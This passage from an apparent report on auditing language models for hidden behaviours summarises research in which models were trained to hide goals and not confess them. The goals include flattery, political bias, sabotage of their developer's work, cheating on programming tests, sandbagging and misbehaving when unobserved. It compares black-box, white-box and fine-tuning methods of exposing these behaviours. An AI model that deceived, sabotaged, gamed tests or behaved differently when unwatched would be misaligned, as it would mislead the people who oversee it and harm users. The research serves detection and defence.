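White-box access also makes repairs easier to target. A tester who sees only outputs can give the provider examples of bad answers to train against, but that training may leave the cause in place. An auditor who traces a failure to a particular part of the model can suggest a more precise repair and check whether it worked.

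### What documents and data add

Casper and colleagues treat documentation, code and training data as a separate kind of access because these materials help auditors decide what to test. For example, if the provider used an unrepresentative group of people to rate the model's answers, an auditor can look for biases the group might have introduced. If the provider's own tests concentrated on English, the auditor can spend more time on other languages. Using the provider's code and settings can also save an auditor weeks of finding the right settings for fine-tuning.

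Documents can also show who was responsible for a fault. When a test shows that the model gives bad answers, an internal report may reveal that the provider knew and released the model anyway. Of this material, the insurer could most reasonably ask for a summary of the provider's internal tests, which would help it choose its own 3,000 prompts.

Lamerton and Roger compared output tests with a search of the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage in support of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. The models did so in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met this condition, and behaved normally with other users.

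The researchers then tried five prompting techniques on these models and four variants. When the auditor did not know the politician's name, there were no detections in 3,150 answers, even though a third of the prompts used knowledge of what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts on one model.

Auditors could search the training data without knowing the name. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were, and its highest ratings picked out poisoned examples. This method became less precise as the poisoned share fell from 12.5 to about 3 per cent. At the lower share, a random sample of 100 has only a 4 per cent chance of containing no poisoned conversations.

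A model can screen a fine-tuning dataset this small in full. Pretraining data is much harder to check because poisoned documents can be far rarer in it, as in the experiment that used 250 of them.

### When varied prompts beat the internals

White-box tools did less well in tests on a larger collection of models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests or invented citations about AI safety. The researchers trained all of them not to admit to their hidden behaviour.

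An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool. At the end of each attempt it could name ten possible behaviours, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Access needed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, a program that runs automated test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
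| Three special prompting techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | Control over the raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with another model writing many varied prompts | Control over the raw text | 51.6–58.0% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | Activations | 22.3% |

The three prompting techniques were writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's turn, and having it continue plain text outside a chat (text completion). None helped when the agent had to write its own prompts, partly because the agent often did not use the techniques. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The improvement came when another model supplied a wide range of prompts.

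One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. When an auditing tool had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model was trained.

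Another model criticised proposed laws on AI. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder pointed it towards AI regulation and raised the number of successes to eight, while the best prompting tools raised it to 15. Internals can therefore provide a useful clue, but in this case the auditor could have got a better one from text.

#### How far the comparison reaches

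The results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Half had learned it from documents describing it and half from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. On document-trained models with the less effective method, the best prompting tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of attempts, and white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On conversation-trained models with the more effective method, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

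The white-box tools may have scored low partly because the agent lacked the skill to use the evidence they produced. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions and missed the cheating.

The comparison also does not measure false accusations. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An insurer choosing a supplier needs to know how often an auditor would make serious accusations against a sound model, and it cannot learn that from these success rates.

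The best "black-box" tools require more access than a chat API normally allows. The auditor has to control the raw text, including the markers that separate speakers' turns. An insurer that runs an open-weight model can do this, but a provider's chat service usually adds the markers itself. For a customer of such a service, the closest comparison is the 35.5 per cent result for ordinary chat.

#### A person reading the transcripts

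Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, provide more evidence that an audit can succeed with outputs alone. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then classified all five correctly within two hours.

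The automated agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but summarising thousands of transcripts obscured it. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. An insurer that uses a model to grade its 3,000 answers should also read the worst-rated answers instead of relying on the average.

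Treutlein and colleagues call these saboteurs "overt" because they had not trained them to hide. The auditing tools also came from a company that knew where sabotage would harm it most. The result shows that a careful person can find obvious misconduct in outputs, but it offers little reassurance about models like the one Marks and colleagues trained to conceal its aim.

### Training part of a model to expose a habit

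Fine-tuning can expose a behaviour that prompts miss. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to misbehave when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, left out obvious dangers, and another ignored flaws in the user's reasoning. Each had a matching model without the hidden behaviour. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers per attack from each model, did not distinguish the two groups.

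The researchers then trained every model on obvious examples of the behaviour, but allowed only a small fraction of its weights to change. A model that already had the behaviour should need less training to show it openly. They measure this by

*R* = *e*(*M*ₚ) / *e*(*M*₁),

where *e* is a judge's score for how strongly a model shows the behaviour, *M*ₚ is the model after training a fraction *p* of its adjustable weights, and *M*₁ is the model after training all of them. If *R* is close to 1 when *p* is small, the model probably had the behaviour already.

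With 5 per cent of the weights, all five models with hidden behaviours showed them more strongly than their matching models did. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen model they came from, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviours fairly clearly.

They also tested an unaltered commercial model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Other researchers had searched extensively for prompts that made it misbehave, and had found some that led it to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. After training on 5 per cent of the adjustable weights, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

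The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but still has to guess the type of behaviour. The fraction of weights trained also matters, since training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many teaches every model the behaviour. One of the five test behaviours, leaving a task unfinished, was hard to teach by training 5 per cent of the weights, even to the model that already had it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

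An insurer with an open-weight model could have a specialist train one copy to favour a particular repair firm and another to adopt an unrelated habit. If the first copy learned much faster, the insurer would have reason to investigate further. Customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot run this test.

### Giving outsiders deeper access securely

Providers have good reason to restrict access, since a leak of the weights would expose their most valuable product and could help people misuse it. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor sends analyses to run on the provider's machines and receives the results but never a copy of the weights. Some combinations of weights and activations would still let an auditor reconstruct part of the model, so Casper and colleagues also want a process for settling disputes over what an auditor may request.

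Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would prefer auditors to work at the provider's offices, but think this isn't feasible for now. No international body has the authority to inspect AI companies, and governments may fear that foreign inspectors are spies. Casper and colleagues are more optimistic and point to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. They disagree less than it seems, because Tlaie and Farrell's objection mainly concerns compulsory inspections across borders. Tlaie and Farrell support voluntary visits in the meantime.

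For remote audits, they consider threats ranging from an access key accidentally posted online to theft by a foreign government. The protection they find most promising is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. In 2025 they did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, was much further from practical use on large models.

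Technical measures also need to protect the auditor from the provider, who could submit a specially prepared model for inspection and sell a different one. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a digital signature or a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This confirms which model the auditor examined, but somebody still has to check that customers receive the same one, with the filters and instructions the audit assumed. Contracts can add penalties for leaks and rules against conflicts of interest, though Tlaie and Farrell caution that confidentiality should not weaken whistleblower protections.

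The insurer would normally read the auditor's report rather than arrange this access itself. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should disclose their access and methods, because a clean result means little without that information. The insurer should also ask which version of the model the auditor examined.

### What deeper access does not settle

Current tools for examining a model's internals do not reliably reveal harmful abilities, although Tlaie and Farrell expect access to the internals to reveal them whatever setting the model is used in. When Sheshadri and colleagues changed models' activations to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads and did worse than with chat alone. In the sandbagging game, probes also reacted to harmless habits. Some of the probes and related methods looked promising after the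 game, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence because the people testing them already knew which models were sandbagging.

Knowing exactly what to look for doesn't prevent false alarms either. Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor the politician's name and the kind of user who would set off the behaviour. In 20 audits of their smallest trained model, the behaviour appeared 40 per cent of the time, while the same model without the training produced loyal-looking answers 70 per cent of the time.

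An inspection can also find nothing when a hidden behaviour is present. Activations depend on what the model is reading, and several of the AuditBench tools recorded them on only 50 general prompts. If the behaviour is inactive on those prompts, the recordings may contain no sign of it. The insurer's 3,000 claim files have the same limitation. Examining the weights doesn't require prompts, but an attacker who knows the method can evade it, as the experiments on reading triggers from weights showed.

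A complete account of how a model processes its input could, in principle, rule out a behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe this as a way to get stronger assurances. But researchers have produced thorough accounts only for simple tasks, and extending them to whole models remains an open problem. Training records can't substitute for such an account, because they show what went into a model but not everything it learned.

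A clean audit can still be useful evidence if the insurer knows how often the method finds known faults. Suppose the insurer thinks one model in 100 has a hidden objective. If an audit finds 58 per cent of hidden objectives, the best rate in AuditBench, and never flags a sound model, a clean result lowers the estimate to about one in 240. At 22.2 per cent, the average rate on the hardest AuditBench models, the estimate falls only to about one in 130. Both estimates are valid only if the hidden objective is as easy to find as the ones researchers planted.
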